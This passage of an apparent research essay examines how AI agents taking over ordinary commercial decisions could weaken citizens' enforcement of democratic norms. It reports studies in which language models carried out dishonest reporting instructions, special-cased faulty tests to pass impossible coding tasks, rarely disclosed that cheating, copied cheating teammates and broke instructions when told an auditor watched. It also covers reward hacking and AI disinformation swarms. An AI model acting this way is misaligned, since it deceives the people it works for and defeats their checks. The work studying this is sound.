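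Graham and Svolik have a simple model of why people who value democracy still vote for undemocratic candidates. A voter's dislike of a candidate is the squared distance between their policies, times a weight for how much policy matters, plus a fixed penalty if the candidate is undemocratic. Suppose the policy scale runs from 0 to 1, the weight is 1, the penalty is 0.1, and the candidates are at 0.25 and 0.75. If both respect democracy, everyone above 0.5 votes for the candidate on the right. If that candidate turns undemocratic, the dividing line moves to 0.6, and voters between 0.5 and 0.6 switch to the other candidate. If the candidates are instead at 0 and 1, the same offence moves the line only to 0.55. Voters care about democracy as much as before, but the range of those who switch is half as wide because switching now means giving up more on policy.

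That is why the authors blame polarisation. They add that supporters of both parties apply a double standard, and that strong partisans are especially lenient with their own side. Primaries don't fix this, because the people who would punish an undemocratic Republican most are Democrats, and most states don't let them vote in the Republican primary.

Answers about invented candidates may not match behaviour at the polls, but one real election points the same way. On the eve of Montana's special election for the House of Representatives in 2017, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Absentee voters had already sent in their ballots and election-day voters had not, so Graham and Svolik could compare the two groups precinct by precinct. Only in politically moderate precincts did voters cross party lines to punish the assault. (Some of them may have been punishing violence as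 such, and not an attack on the press.)

A loss of 3.5 points is small, but it can decide a close election. With two candidates, it would defeat someone heading for 53% of the vote but not someone heading for 60%. Electoral punishment may therefore restrain politicians in marginal seats while doing almost nothing in safe ones, and Graham and Svolik think this helps explain why gerrymandering and voter suppression persist in American states. Voters can also punish politicians in other ways. *Voting Against Autocracy* (Svolik 2023) distinguishes switching sides from backlash and disengagement, and a choice between two profiles mainly tests switching.

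### What each side expects of the other

The coordination theory in the previous section predicts that people's willingness to defend the rules will depend on what they expect from others. Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*. In a survey of 1,973 Americans, supporters of each party were willing to subvert democratic norms to the extent that they thought the other party's supporters would. Then, in experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 people, the researchers showed participants that the other side was more committed to democratic norms than they had believed. This made them more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

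In a 2025 replication, which an online atlas of replications lists under Braley and colleagues, people whose beliefs were corrected were again less willing to subvert democratic norms than a control group. Their willingness was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 in the control group. The standardised effect was 8% larger than the original one.

Of all the evidence here, this supports the first premise most directly. Democrats and Republicans who each want to keep the rules can abandon them because they misjudge the other side, much like the two groups in Weingast's game. But people's expectations come partly from leaders, and the experiments don't show that the change would last through an election campaign, when many politicians have an interest in telling voters that the other side is about to cheat.

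### Whether public support helps democracies last

Voters might matter in a slower way, by making democracy seem legitimate and therefore hard to attack. Political scientists have believed this since the 1950s on rather little evidence. The main difficulty is Barry's objection that democracy may produce its own supporters.

*Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?* (Claassen, 2019) tried to get around this by following countries over time. Claassen pooled 1,390 national surveys from 14 projects and used a statistical model to fill the gaps between them, which gave yearly estimates of public support for democracy in 135 countries for up to 29 years. He then predicted each country's democracy score from its scores in the two previous years, public support in the previous year, and other factors such as wealth and the state of democracy in neighbouring countries. Because the model includes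 past democracy scores, the estimate for public support reflects only changes in democracy that the country's recent scores don't predict.

Support did help, most clearly in countries that were already democratic. The estimated effect there was 0.318 (standard error 0.108). In autocracies it was 0.090 (standard error 0.210), which is indistinguishable from zero. A second model, which allowed for lasting differences between countries such as their colonial history, also found an effect in democracies. Its estimate for autocracies was about as large but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

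Then Tai, Hu and Solt (2022) pointed out in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty* that nobody observes "support for democracy" directly. Claassen's yearly figures are estimates, sometimes for years with no survey, and he had used them in the second stage of his analysis as if they were exact. When Tai and colleagues carried the uncertainty through the calculation and changed nothing else, the effect of support was no longer statistically significant. They then added about a third more survey results, which made the estimates of the effect more precise, as they expected, but also moved them much closer to zero. In 2024 they published a correction that removed 19 surveys biased towards cities and improved their handling of people who hadn't answered, but the conclusion stayed the same.

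So Claassen's finding is not safe to rely on. But the reply doesn't show that public support is useless. According to the reply, support may matter over the long run even if year-to-year changes in it tell us little. It also raises doubts about the survey questions, since asking whether democracy is a good way to run a country doesn't reveal what a person would give up for it. Graham and Svolik's respondents would give up rather little.

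There is also a gap between all this work and the claim that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell make, which is about what people do, and expect others to do, when somebody breaks a rule. A person can tell a pollster that democracy is wonderful and still keep quiet when the government pressures his employer, while another who is lukewarm about democracy in the abstract might refuse to sack a colleague for her politics.

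### Norms that kept people out

Some critics have a different objection, which would remain even if ordinary people were very good at upholding norms. In *Democracy is Norm Erosion*, the political theorist Corey Robin (2018) objects to using norms as the standard at all. He imagines a left-wing president with a radical Congress arriving in 2020 and meeting the same warnings about norm erosion that commentators were aiming at Donald Trump in 2018. Robin argues that we can't tell whether the erosion of a norm is good or bad without asking whether that norm serves democracy.

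American history gives him a strong case, as Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves recount. After the Civil War, white Southern Democrats saw Black voters as a threat to their whole way of life and fought the Republicans with legal trickery and violence. The two parties learned to tolerate each other only after the Republicans gave up on Reconstruction, the attempt to build a multiracial democracy in the South. Between 1885 and 1908, all 11 former Confederate states passed poll taxes, literacy tests and similar laws. Black turnout in the South fell from 61% in 1880 to 2% in 1912. The courtesy between the parties that later generations admired was, in the words of the American Educator essay, "built upon racial exclusion".

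Christopher Parker (2018), in *Discussion of Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt's How Democracies Die*, credits them for saying so but thinks they draw the wrong lesson when they advise against contentious politics. In 1964, 74% of white Americans thought that Black people were pushing too fast for civil rights. Marches, sit-ins and freedom rides offended that majority, disrupted white businesses and, in Parker's view, produced the legislation that ended Jim Crow. A citizen who punished whatever most white neighbours disapproved of would have punished the protesters.

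Ziblatt answered, in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, that a democracy can't succeed by sticking to every current norm, but that mutual toleration and forbearance remain crucial despite their history. This seems right, since losing parties have to accept defeat in a multiracial democracy as much as in a segregated one. But his answer doesn't explain how to tell which norms to keep. Hadfield and her co-authors offer a partial answer with two conditions, equal worth and institutions that the members can reshape. Jim Crow failed both, and the protesters had good reason to break its rules because it had taken away their other means of changing them.

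Mutual toleration is a harder case because the norm itself, accepting your opponents as legitimate, is unobjectionable. Yet the people observing it had first agreed to leave out millions of others. Watching how members treat one another doesn't show who counts as a member or what was sacrificed for peace. Everyday conduct therefore sustains democracy only where the order people enforce includes everyone and doesn't sacrifice some people to keep the peace.

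### What leaders need from everybody else

The everyday-conduct view can answer Bartels. If a country slipped from the good equilibrium of Weingast's game into the bad one, public opinion would stay stable while democracy collapsed, because the two equilibria differ only in people's expectations. On this reading, citizens' passivity is itself a form of conduct, and the ruler relies on it. Svolik makes a similar point without game theory. According to Democracy Digest's *Populocracy*, he argues that aspiring autocrats succeed only when a divided public gives them the chance, and that Chávez, Putin and Erdoğan all had the tacit or open consent of large parts of their electorates.

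Bartels thinks the main check on a leader is opposition from prominent allies. When Trump suggested postponing the 2020 election, Republican leaders in Congress rejected the idea at once and it went no further. After the election they were divided, and two-thirds of House Republicans voted against accepting electoral votes. A leader can more easily get around refusals by less prominent people. The American Educator essay describes officials, including inspectors general, who would not serve the president's personal interests and were replaced by loyalists. But a leader can do this only while willing replacements are available and enough voters tolerate it.

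The evidence supports only a modest version of the first premise. Leaders start the damage, and public attitudes measured in surveys predict little of it in the short run. But how far leaders get depends on whether allies, officials and voters go along, and the experiments by Braley and colleagues suggest that people's expectations of one another affect whether they do. None of these studies measured what employers, suppliers or customers contribute. The second premise, that ordinary citizens' part is large enough to matter, is therefore still a plausible conjecture for everyday business.

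## What changes when AI agents replace people in ordinary dealings

If that conjecture is right, purchasing managers, shopkeepers and customers restrain rule-breakers by refusing to deal with them. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's third premise is that AI agents will take over many of these people's decisions, and their fourth is that everyone else will behave differently as a result.

A test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed in 2023 shows how many decisions an AI agent could take over from people. To pass, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to design a product, find a manufacturer, write advertisements, file safety documents, set prices, answer complaints and perhaps hire people. This work isn't politics in the usual sense, but democratic legislatures wrote the laws that forbid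 the agent to discriminate in hiring or fix prices with competitors. The agent will also face choices that the law leaves open, such as whether to hire a warehouse worker with a criminal record or drop a supplier that has taken a public stance on transgender rights. Employees make choices like these every day, mostly without connecting them to democracy.

### An agent that chooses suppliers

The main example Hadfield and her co-authors use is an agent that a large retailer tells to choose suppliers by price, quality and record of keeping to contracts. With hundreds of products and perhaps thousands of suppliers, monitoring every choice would be expensive. The paper describes five situations that the retailer's criteria don't settle, and varies the details to show how much depends on them.

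Suppose an AI agent handles a retailer's purchasing, and a local elected official writes to urge the retailer to stop buying from a supplier. If the reason is that the supplier opposed the official's re-election, an agent that complies uses the retailer's buying power to punish political opposition. If the official alleges unfair labour practices, the request may be reasonable, but it matters whether a court or regulator has found any. If the reason is that the supplier insulted a wealthy resident, complying would give the rich a protection that other people don't get.

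Suppose a retailer is deciding whether to drop a long-standing supplier over a question of unpaid taxes. Many people on social media may be accusing the supplier of not paying, or a lower court may have found it guilty. The court's finding is much better evidence, although an appeal could overturn it. Or the supplier may only have expressed political support for people who don't pay, in which case dropping it would punish an opinion.

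Sometimes the retailer itself is in the wrong. Suppose a supplier has won a small claims judgment against it over old bills and wants the money before delivering the current order. An agent that goes by bargaining power alone will pay if the retailer can't do without the supplier. If the supplier needs the retailer's business, the agent can probably get the goods without paying. Whether the supplier gets its money then depends on its market position, even though the court's ruling is the same.

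In the fourth situation, a salesperson for a prospective supplier sends emails that disparage a racial group or a political party. Hadfield and her co-authors imagine that one democratic community might want the agent to take account of contempt for anti-discrimination law but ignore criticism of parties. Another might consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to commerce, and a third might want the agent to reject any supplier whose staff attack people in business correspondence. An agent that knows only what democracy requires in general can't tell which of these communities it is working in.

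The last case involves a supplier that has been delivering late and offers a retailer's AI agent something to keep its contract. Offering a lower price is ordinary business, but offering a payment into the agent's own cryptocurrency wallet is a bribe. An agent loyal to the retailer would refuse the bribe because it would harm the retailer. The supplier might instead offer to tell a regulator, falsely, that the retailer's competitor has sold unsafe products. The retailer would gain from that, so loyalty to the retailer gives the agent no reason to refuse.

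### Why instructions run out

The retailer could tell its agent to ignore political pressure, pay any valid judgment and refuse corrupt offers, which would settle many of these cases. But *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives reasons to think that no such list of instructions will ever be complete.

A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible circumstance, but people rarely write one. If a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the parties presumably don't mean the deal to hold if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas turn up rotten. Nobody thinks of everything, and a clause for every remote possibility costs more to draft than it is worth. Some things are impossible to describe precisely or to prove to a court. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or have a judge decide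 once more is known.

Most of these reasons also apply to the goals that developers give AI systems. When OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the program learned to circle collecting points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such mismatches between the stated goal and the real one "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Human contracts work because law and custom fill their gaps. If a buyer and a farmer never discussed rot, a court could tell them what their contract implies about it, and so could most other farmers. Similarly, a purchasing manager whose boss has mentioned only price, quality and reliability doesn't conclude that making false safety complaints is acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can use law and custom to interpret its instructions, as people do.

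Law and custom also have gaps, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An agent instructed to "obey the law" still wouldn't know whether a lower court's finding is reason enough to drop a supplier while an appeal is pending. No general rule can cover every case, so the agent would have to predict what a court or the community would decide, and the answer may change from year to year.

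An agent that optimises hard can make gaps in its instructions worse, because it may sacrifice what they leave out to improve what they include. If the retailer scores the agent on costs, withholding money that a court has ordered the retailer to pay a supplier improves the agent's score, while the damage to the court's authority isn't counted.

Still, the incompleteness argument shows only that some gaps will always remain, not that they will be numerous or important. Current agents run on language models trained on an enormous amount of writing about how people treat one another, so they may fill many of these gaps much as an employee would. Experiments on delegation to AI have begun to test how reliably they do this.

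### How deterrence can fail

A worked example with invented numbers shows how agents could weaken a firm's reasons to obey the law, and how many agents it would take.

Suppose a supplier would gain 10 by ignoring a court judgment that no official will enforce. It has 100 customers, each worth 0.25 to it, and 60 of them would leave if it ignored the judgment. Losing them would cost it 15, so it obeys. Now suppose that agents that never leave replace a share *a* of the customers, taking the same proportion of those who would have left as of those who would have stayed. The loss falls to 15(1 − *a*). Once *a* exceeds one third, the loss is less than 10 and the supplier does better by ignoring the court, even though the remaining people are no more tolerant than before.

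Deterrence can survive if some of the agents leave. If a fraction *q* of them leave, the supplier loses 25 × [0.6(1 − *a*) + *qa*], and it obeys as long as this loss is at least 10.

| Share of customers that are agents | Supplier's loss if no agent leaves | Fraction of agents that must leave for the supplier to obey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Not applicable |
| One fifth | 12 | 0 |
| One third | 10 | 0 (the break-even point) |
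| One half | 7.5 | 1 in 5 |
| Three quarters | 3.75 | 1 in 3 |
| All | 0 | 2 in 5 |

AI agents can be much less strict than the people they replace, 60% of whom would have left. But they can't be totally indifferent once they make up a large part of the market.

The order in which customers start using agents also matters. If the 40 people who would have stayed anyway switch first, deterrence holds until more than 60% of customers use agents. If the people who care about court orders switch first, it fails at just over 20%. Someone who would have left in disgust may not have told their agent that they would, and may never learn about the judgment because the agent now does the shopping.

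The illustration so far assumes that people decide independently. In the experiments by Braley and colleagues, people kept to democratic norms more readily when they thought the other side would, and customers may be similar. Suppose 20 of the 60 would leave whatever happens, and the other 40 would leave only if they expected at least 50 of the 100 customers to go. With no agents, all 60 can leave and their expectations prove correct. If agents that never leave replace one fifth of the customers, 80 people remain, of whom 16 would leave whatever happens and 32 would leave if enough others did. Even if all of them left, they would number only 48, which is short of 50. The 32 therefore stay, only 16 leave, and the supplier loses 4. If people decided independently, all 48 would leave, and the supplier would lose 12 and obey. The share of agents at which deterrence fails has fallen from one third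 to one sixth.

The same sensitivity can help. If just two of the 20 agents also leave, the total can reach 50 again, which gives the 32 people a reason to leave.

Agents also differ from people because many of them run on the same few models. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that prices can still reflect what people want when shopping agents make mistakes, provided that each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out. Boycotts are similarly vulnerable when agents share a model. If half the customers use one model, either all of those agents leave or none do. The supplier could also run the model beforehand to find out how the agents would react to an unpaid judgment, which it can't do with 50 strangers.

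The figure of 60 is the weakest point in the illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how many real buyers would leave. If fewer than 40 customers would have left in the first place, the supplier never had reason to fear them, and agents remove no check on its behavior. Agents also currently handle well under 1% of consumer transactions, far below a sixth, let alone a third. Their share could reach those levels sooner in business purchasing, where a single retailer's agent may account for most of a small supplier's sales.

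### Fake and distorted opinion

If people's refusals depend on what they expect others to do, AI can weaken the enforcement of norms by changing those expectations alone. Disinformation researchers have studied this part of the problem most.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), writing in *Science*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas, which could study a community's slang and concerns, test different messages and stay for months. Older botnets were easier to detect because they mostly posted the same things at the same times.

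The most direct danger to norms is what Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus, in which many seemingly independent voices agree and people adjust their views to match what they think their neighbours believe. In the illustration, a swarm could defeat the boycott by convincing the 32 hesitant customers that hardly anyone else was leaving, even if everyone still thought court judgments mattered. Conversely, a competitor could use a swarm to accuse a supplier of evading tax, and an agent might treat the accusations from "many people on social media" as evidence of the supplier's reputation.

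Schroeder and colleagues also describe swarms that harass journalists and officials until they withdraw from public life, and swarms that spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seems acceptable. Some of this propaganda could reach people through other AI systems. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that the text will end up in the training data of language models.

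How much of this will happen is uncertain, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional claims. The best-known earlier case is a reason not to exaggerate them. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour limited that operation in ways that AI could overcome. But full-scale swarms "remain theoretical", according to UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, a summary from a co-author's university. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), which concerns Africa, still presents them as a plausible scenario. People may also grow more sceptical of strangers online and rely more on accountable news outlets.

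People can form false beliefs about others even if every account belongs to a real person. Sarkar and Hadfield (2024), in *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, model people who decide whether to express an opinion online and how fiercely. Each person has a fixed opinion, from 0 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support). Speaking is more rewarding for people with stronger views, more pleasant among allies and less pleasant among opponents. It also has drawbacks, such as the time it takes or the risk of a moderator's penalty.

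For a supporter who expects others to keep quiet, speaking is worthwhile only if the strength of his or her opinion exceeds *α* / (1 + *n*(*λ* − 1)), where *α* is the disincentive to speak, *n* is the share of people on the same side, and *λ* is the boost from talking to an ally. In another invented example, *α* is 0.9, opinion is evenly split and an ally doubles the reward, so the threshold is 0.6. By symmetry, opponents speak only if they are below 0.4, and everyone in between stays silent. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, the two sides' true averages are 0.75 and 0.25, but the averages among those who speak are 0.8 and 0.2. The more heated other people become, the less a moderate gains by joining in, since opponents make it unpleasant and allies have already made the point. Sarkar and Hadfield call this rational silence.

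The model then adds organisations, such as partisan media, that can influence what people believe each side thinks. An organisation that wants visible opinion to lean towards approval does best by exaggerating how extreme its opponents are. If it believes that opponents average about 0.4, it should portray them as averaging about 0.2, so that moderates expect conflict and stay silent. In simulations with 100 users, fewer people spoke than when there was no organisation, and people came to think that the other side was more extreme than it was. Stricter moderation, applied equally to everyone, made matters worse because it silenced moderates first.

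These users are simulated and their payoffs are assumed, so the results show how the distortion could arise but not how large it is. Sarkar and Hadfield cite a meta-analysis of 66 studies that supports part of the mechanism by linking people's willingness to speak to what they think others believe. Hostility between the sides also appears to affect democratic norms. AlphaGalileo's *Is Political Polarization Dangerous?* reports on experiments that reduced polarisation by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Participants became more supportive of democratic principles and less willing to discriminate against political opponents.

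An agent that tries to learn a community's norms from what people post would learn mostly from those who speak up, as would a legislator who uses social media to gauge public opinion.

### What else agents could damage or repair

Agents could affect democracy in ways that have little to do with who refuses to buy from whom. Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, surveyed these effects in 2025 for the same Knight First Amendment Institute project. They looked for features of agents that make a benefit or a harm more likely, and did not try to forecast the overall effect.

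Some of the harms are economic. Americans earn more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had revenues of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If agents took over even a modest part of that paid work, these companies could double or triple their revenues, and their political weight could grow accordingly. Lazar and Cuéllar also cite research finding that rising inequality strongly predicts democratic backsliding. This is compatible with Carothers and Hartnett's doubts about prosperity, because they compared growth in average income, which can rise while inequality gets worse.

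Other harms come from agents' position between people and everything else. If a few platforms supply the agents through which people shop, read and deal with officials, those platforms will govern far more of life than they do now. AI companions raise a more personal worry. Lazar and Cuéllar doubt that advertising, however well targeted, changes many minds, but they think relationships can, because people want the approval of those they trust. Until now it took a human being's time to build such a relationship with each target. They admit that nobody yet knows how well AI companions would do it. (Their further concern, about officials who command a perfectly obedient workforce of agents, belongs with the question of when agents should refuse orders.)

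However, agents could enforce norms more diligently than the people they replace. Hardly any customer looks up a shop's court record before buying a kettle, because it isn't worth the trouble, but an agent can do it for every order with almost no effort. In the table, agents that leave two times in five keep the supplier obedient without help from people. Agents that left every time would have a stronger effect, though whether software ought to punish anyone is a separate question.

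Lazar and Cuéllar describe three roles in which agents could strengthen citizens directly. An agent could help people work out what they want and act on it, for example by filtering the news in their interest rather than a platform's. It could shield them by watching for manipulation or hiding their data from companies and governments. It could also act as their advocate, helping someone answer a lawsuit meant to silence them or letting a civic group consult a million members and coordinate their actions. These roles matter for norms because people who can coordinate easily have less reason to fear that they will be resisting alone.

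There is some evidence for the first role. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true information from false, though an ordinary internet search helped about as much. It also describes Operação Serenata de Amor, a 2016 Brazilian project whose software picked out suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and published them for citizens to examine. *Breaking False Polarization* (Nijs, 2025) found that telling people what others actually do eased worries that came from misjudging how polarised society was. An AI agent with access to reliable surveys could routinely give people this information.

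AI agents could also serve a dictator. Towards its end, the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch some 16 million people, and Page points out that AI could watch every citizen for a fraction of the cost. Page argues that agents can strengthen citizens only if they serve the people who use them, and that no company should have much central control over what they tell people.

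Lazar and Cuéllar would not hand over all political participation, even to a loyal agent. Part of its value comes from participating in person, because people who argue with their fellow citizens sometimes come to see a problem from the others' point of view. If an agent speaks for a minority that others have always left out, the members of that minority are still not taking part themselves.

### Firms were impersonal already

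Businesses acted through impersonal systems long before AI agents. Price-comparison websites rank shops without regard to their court records, automated credit checks turn customers away, and a corporation is a kind of artificial person that can own property and sue. Democracies have survived all of these. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats software agents as another way of coordinating an economy, alongside price, contract and hierarchy, which sounds more like a change of degree than a break.

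One reply is that people still helped run those systems. A manager could overrule the credit check, and a clerk who noticed that the firm was ignoring a court could complain, tell a newspaper or resign. An agent that handles a purchase from start to finish removes most of these people. Earlier automation also replaced less of the customer's own judgment, so a firm that behaved badly still had to deal with human buyers.

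Impersonal systems have also weakened at least one protected norm already, the one against price-fixing. Hadfield and Koh describe simulated markets in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Managers who agreed by telephone to do the same would have broken competition law. This is not a crisis of democracy, but it is the kind of slow change that the fourth premise predicts, and no one had to intend it.

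Some harms from AI are easy to miss because each separate act looks innocent. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a public consultation in which every comment comes from a verified citizen, but AI has helped to write most of them. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared a great deal. Once anyone can produce one in a minute, officials can misread what the public wants even though nobody has cheated. They also argue that institutions are accountable to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and participation, and that they will become less accountable as AI replaces both. The paper is a working draft that describes these mechanisms but doesn't measure them.

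Democracies survived the rise of corporations by regulating them with competition, labour and anti-discrimination laws, often after decades of damage. This history supports the view that democracies can adapt to AI agents, but it doesn't show that they would be fine without trying.

The objection is stronger when it concerns how people already behave. If purchasing departments mostly ignore court records now, agents that ignore them change very little, and agents with even a simple rule about unpaid judgments would be an improvement. The premises are more convincing for conduct that people do resist today, such as an official's demand to punish an opponent. One employee's reluctance can seriously hinder such a demand, and a company that hands the decision to an indifferent agent loses that resistance.

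## What experiments show about AI and human norms

When a company hands a decision to software, how much resistance to bad instructions it loses depends on how often people and software each refuse them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by paying people to act on other people's instructions, some of them dishonest, and giving the same instructions to language models.

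### Dishonest instructions

In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning a cent per point reported. Everybody saw the same rolls, which totaled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Of the people who reported for themselves, 95% told the truth.

Other participants handed the reporting to a simple program. Some wrote a rule for each possible die roll. Others picked one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from (honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes). The rest set the program's goal on a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 75% stayed honest when they wrote rules, about 50% when they chose the training data, and only about 15% when they set a goal. This experiment had 597 participants. In another, with 801, delegation was optional. About half chose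 to delegate, and they behaved almost the same way as those who had been required to.

The dial somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because only people who chose the maximum accuracy setting counted as honest, and anyone one notch lower counted as partly cheating. But the results held when the researchers compared the reported rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. Similarly, a retailer that tells its agent only to cut costs never has to tell it to ignore a court judgment.

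To compare people with language models, the researchers had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human and one for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and those for the machine did so no more often than those for the human. Another 975 people then acted as agents, with a bonus for following the instructions. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, people carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 carried out 93%. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and GPT-4 received those meant for people.

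The tax version is closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their earnings, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. This is how agents responded to an instruction to cheat fully:

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 were fully honest equally often. When they were not, people often complied only partly, while GPT-4 nearly always complied fully. Partial compliance may be an important part of how human employees resist. An official who wants a supplier punished may get less help from a reluctant purchasing manager than from software, even if the manager never refuses.

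The researchers also tested warnings on four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. With no warning, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the fully dishonest die-roll instructions and the others 98%. The warnings ranged from a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness to an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. Each appeared either in the system-level instructions that precede a conversation or at the end of the user's message. Every warning made GPT-4 mostly honest. For the other three models, cheating remained the most common response unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax game, milder reminders also worked on every model except Llama, provided they came with the user's message. A ban that has to name the offence does little to prevent offences nobody anticipated, which is the problem with fixed instructions described in the sixth premise.

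In a supplementary experiment, principals chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The game had only 25 cents at stake and can't predict how a market would behave, but it gives some reason to doubt that customers will reward companies for selling honest agents. However, in both the die-roll and tax studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

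### Newer models

These four models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the die-roll and tax tasks on current ones. The closest recent work gives AI agents programming tasks that they can't complete honestly. One task asks for a function that recognises leap years, but one of its five tests wrongly expects 1900 to be a leap year. An agent can report the faulty test, or it can cheat, for example by writing code that gives the wrong answer only for 1900.

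Current models differ widely on these tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 83 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 78. When these three cheated, they clearly explained the problem to the user only 27% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier never chosen the dishonest shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, so a model's answers about what it would do can be a poor predictor of what it does.

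Nobody asked the models to cheat in these tasks, so the results don't show whether current models would obey an order to lie, as the older ones did. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested whether agents in simulated businesses, with access to email, customer records and telephones, followed European law on AI and data protection. It concluded that neither instructions, the law nor the model providers' own policies constrained what the agents did.

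One agent's conduct can also affect another's. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave impossible programming tasks to 420 teams. Each team had three agents running on the same model, one of seven current models tested, and a fourth member whose messages the researchers had written. The fourth member said it had cheated and that "everyone does it", said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or stayed silent. Agents cheated 62.9% of the time with a silent teammate, 66.2% with one that said it had cheated and 55.7% with an honest one. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal when the teammate had said it cheated, compared with 3.4% when the teammate had stayed silent.

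The changes are small overall because some models nearly always or never cheat, and the teammate influenced only the models in between. Still, an honest teammate reduced cheating about twice as much as a cheating one increased it. Supervision was less useful. When the researchers told agents that a human auditor was reading the team's chat, the agents discussed their tasks twice as often, although the instructions forbade it. If agents in a market respond to one another like this, a few that visibly honour court judgments might improve the others' behaviour, but the evidence comes only from teams of programming agents.

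### How people treat machines

The fourth premise is that people will change their own behaviour because of what agents do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with machines. Researchers have repeatedly found that people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, an effect called the machine penalty. Some studies also find that people exploit machines more readily and feel less guilty about it.

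One experiment in their review, by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in 2019, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the partners learned they were playing with bots. People may even exploit machines that behave well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model in which a population adapts to living alongside programmed agents and becomes less cooperative if those agents seem cooperative enough.

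If this carries over to business, a supplier that deals fairly with human buyers might feel free to cheat a retailer's AI agent. Agents could then weaken the norm of honest dealing without breaking any rules themselves.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, expected to find a machine penalty in groups too. They had groups of three people and one programmed player play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Each player is tempted to let the others contribute, because if everyone gives everything, each ends up with 150 tokens, but a player who gives nothing while the others give everything gets 212.5, leaving the others with 112.5 each.

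The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Their two main hypotheses were that the AI label would make people contribute less and respond less to the group's norms, and that it would make the group's habits of cooperation carry over less to a later one-off prisoner's dilemma with another member. The results from 236 participants supported neither. Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to between 30 and 40 under both labels. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 5. Cooperation in the later game didn't depend on the label either.

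The programmed player's behavior is more relevant to the fourth premise than the label researchers gave it. Depending on the group, it always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. None of these strategies significantly changed what people contributed. This is evidence against the fear that one indifferent agent will quickly corrupt a group, but there are reasons to expect a different result elsewhere. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who was holding back, and they had no way to punish anyone. People were also in the majority. Mutzner and colleagues point to an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which the machine penalty did appear when participants believed that all their partners were machines. In that experiment, only rewards and punishments together closed the gap.

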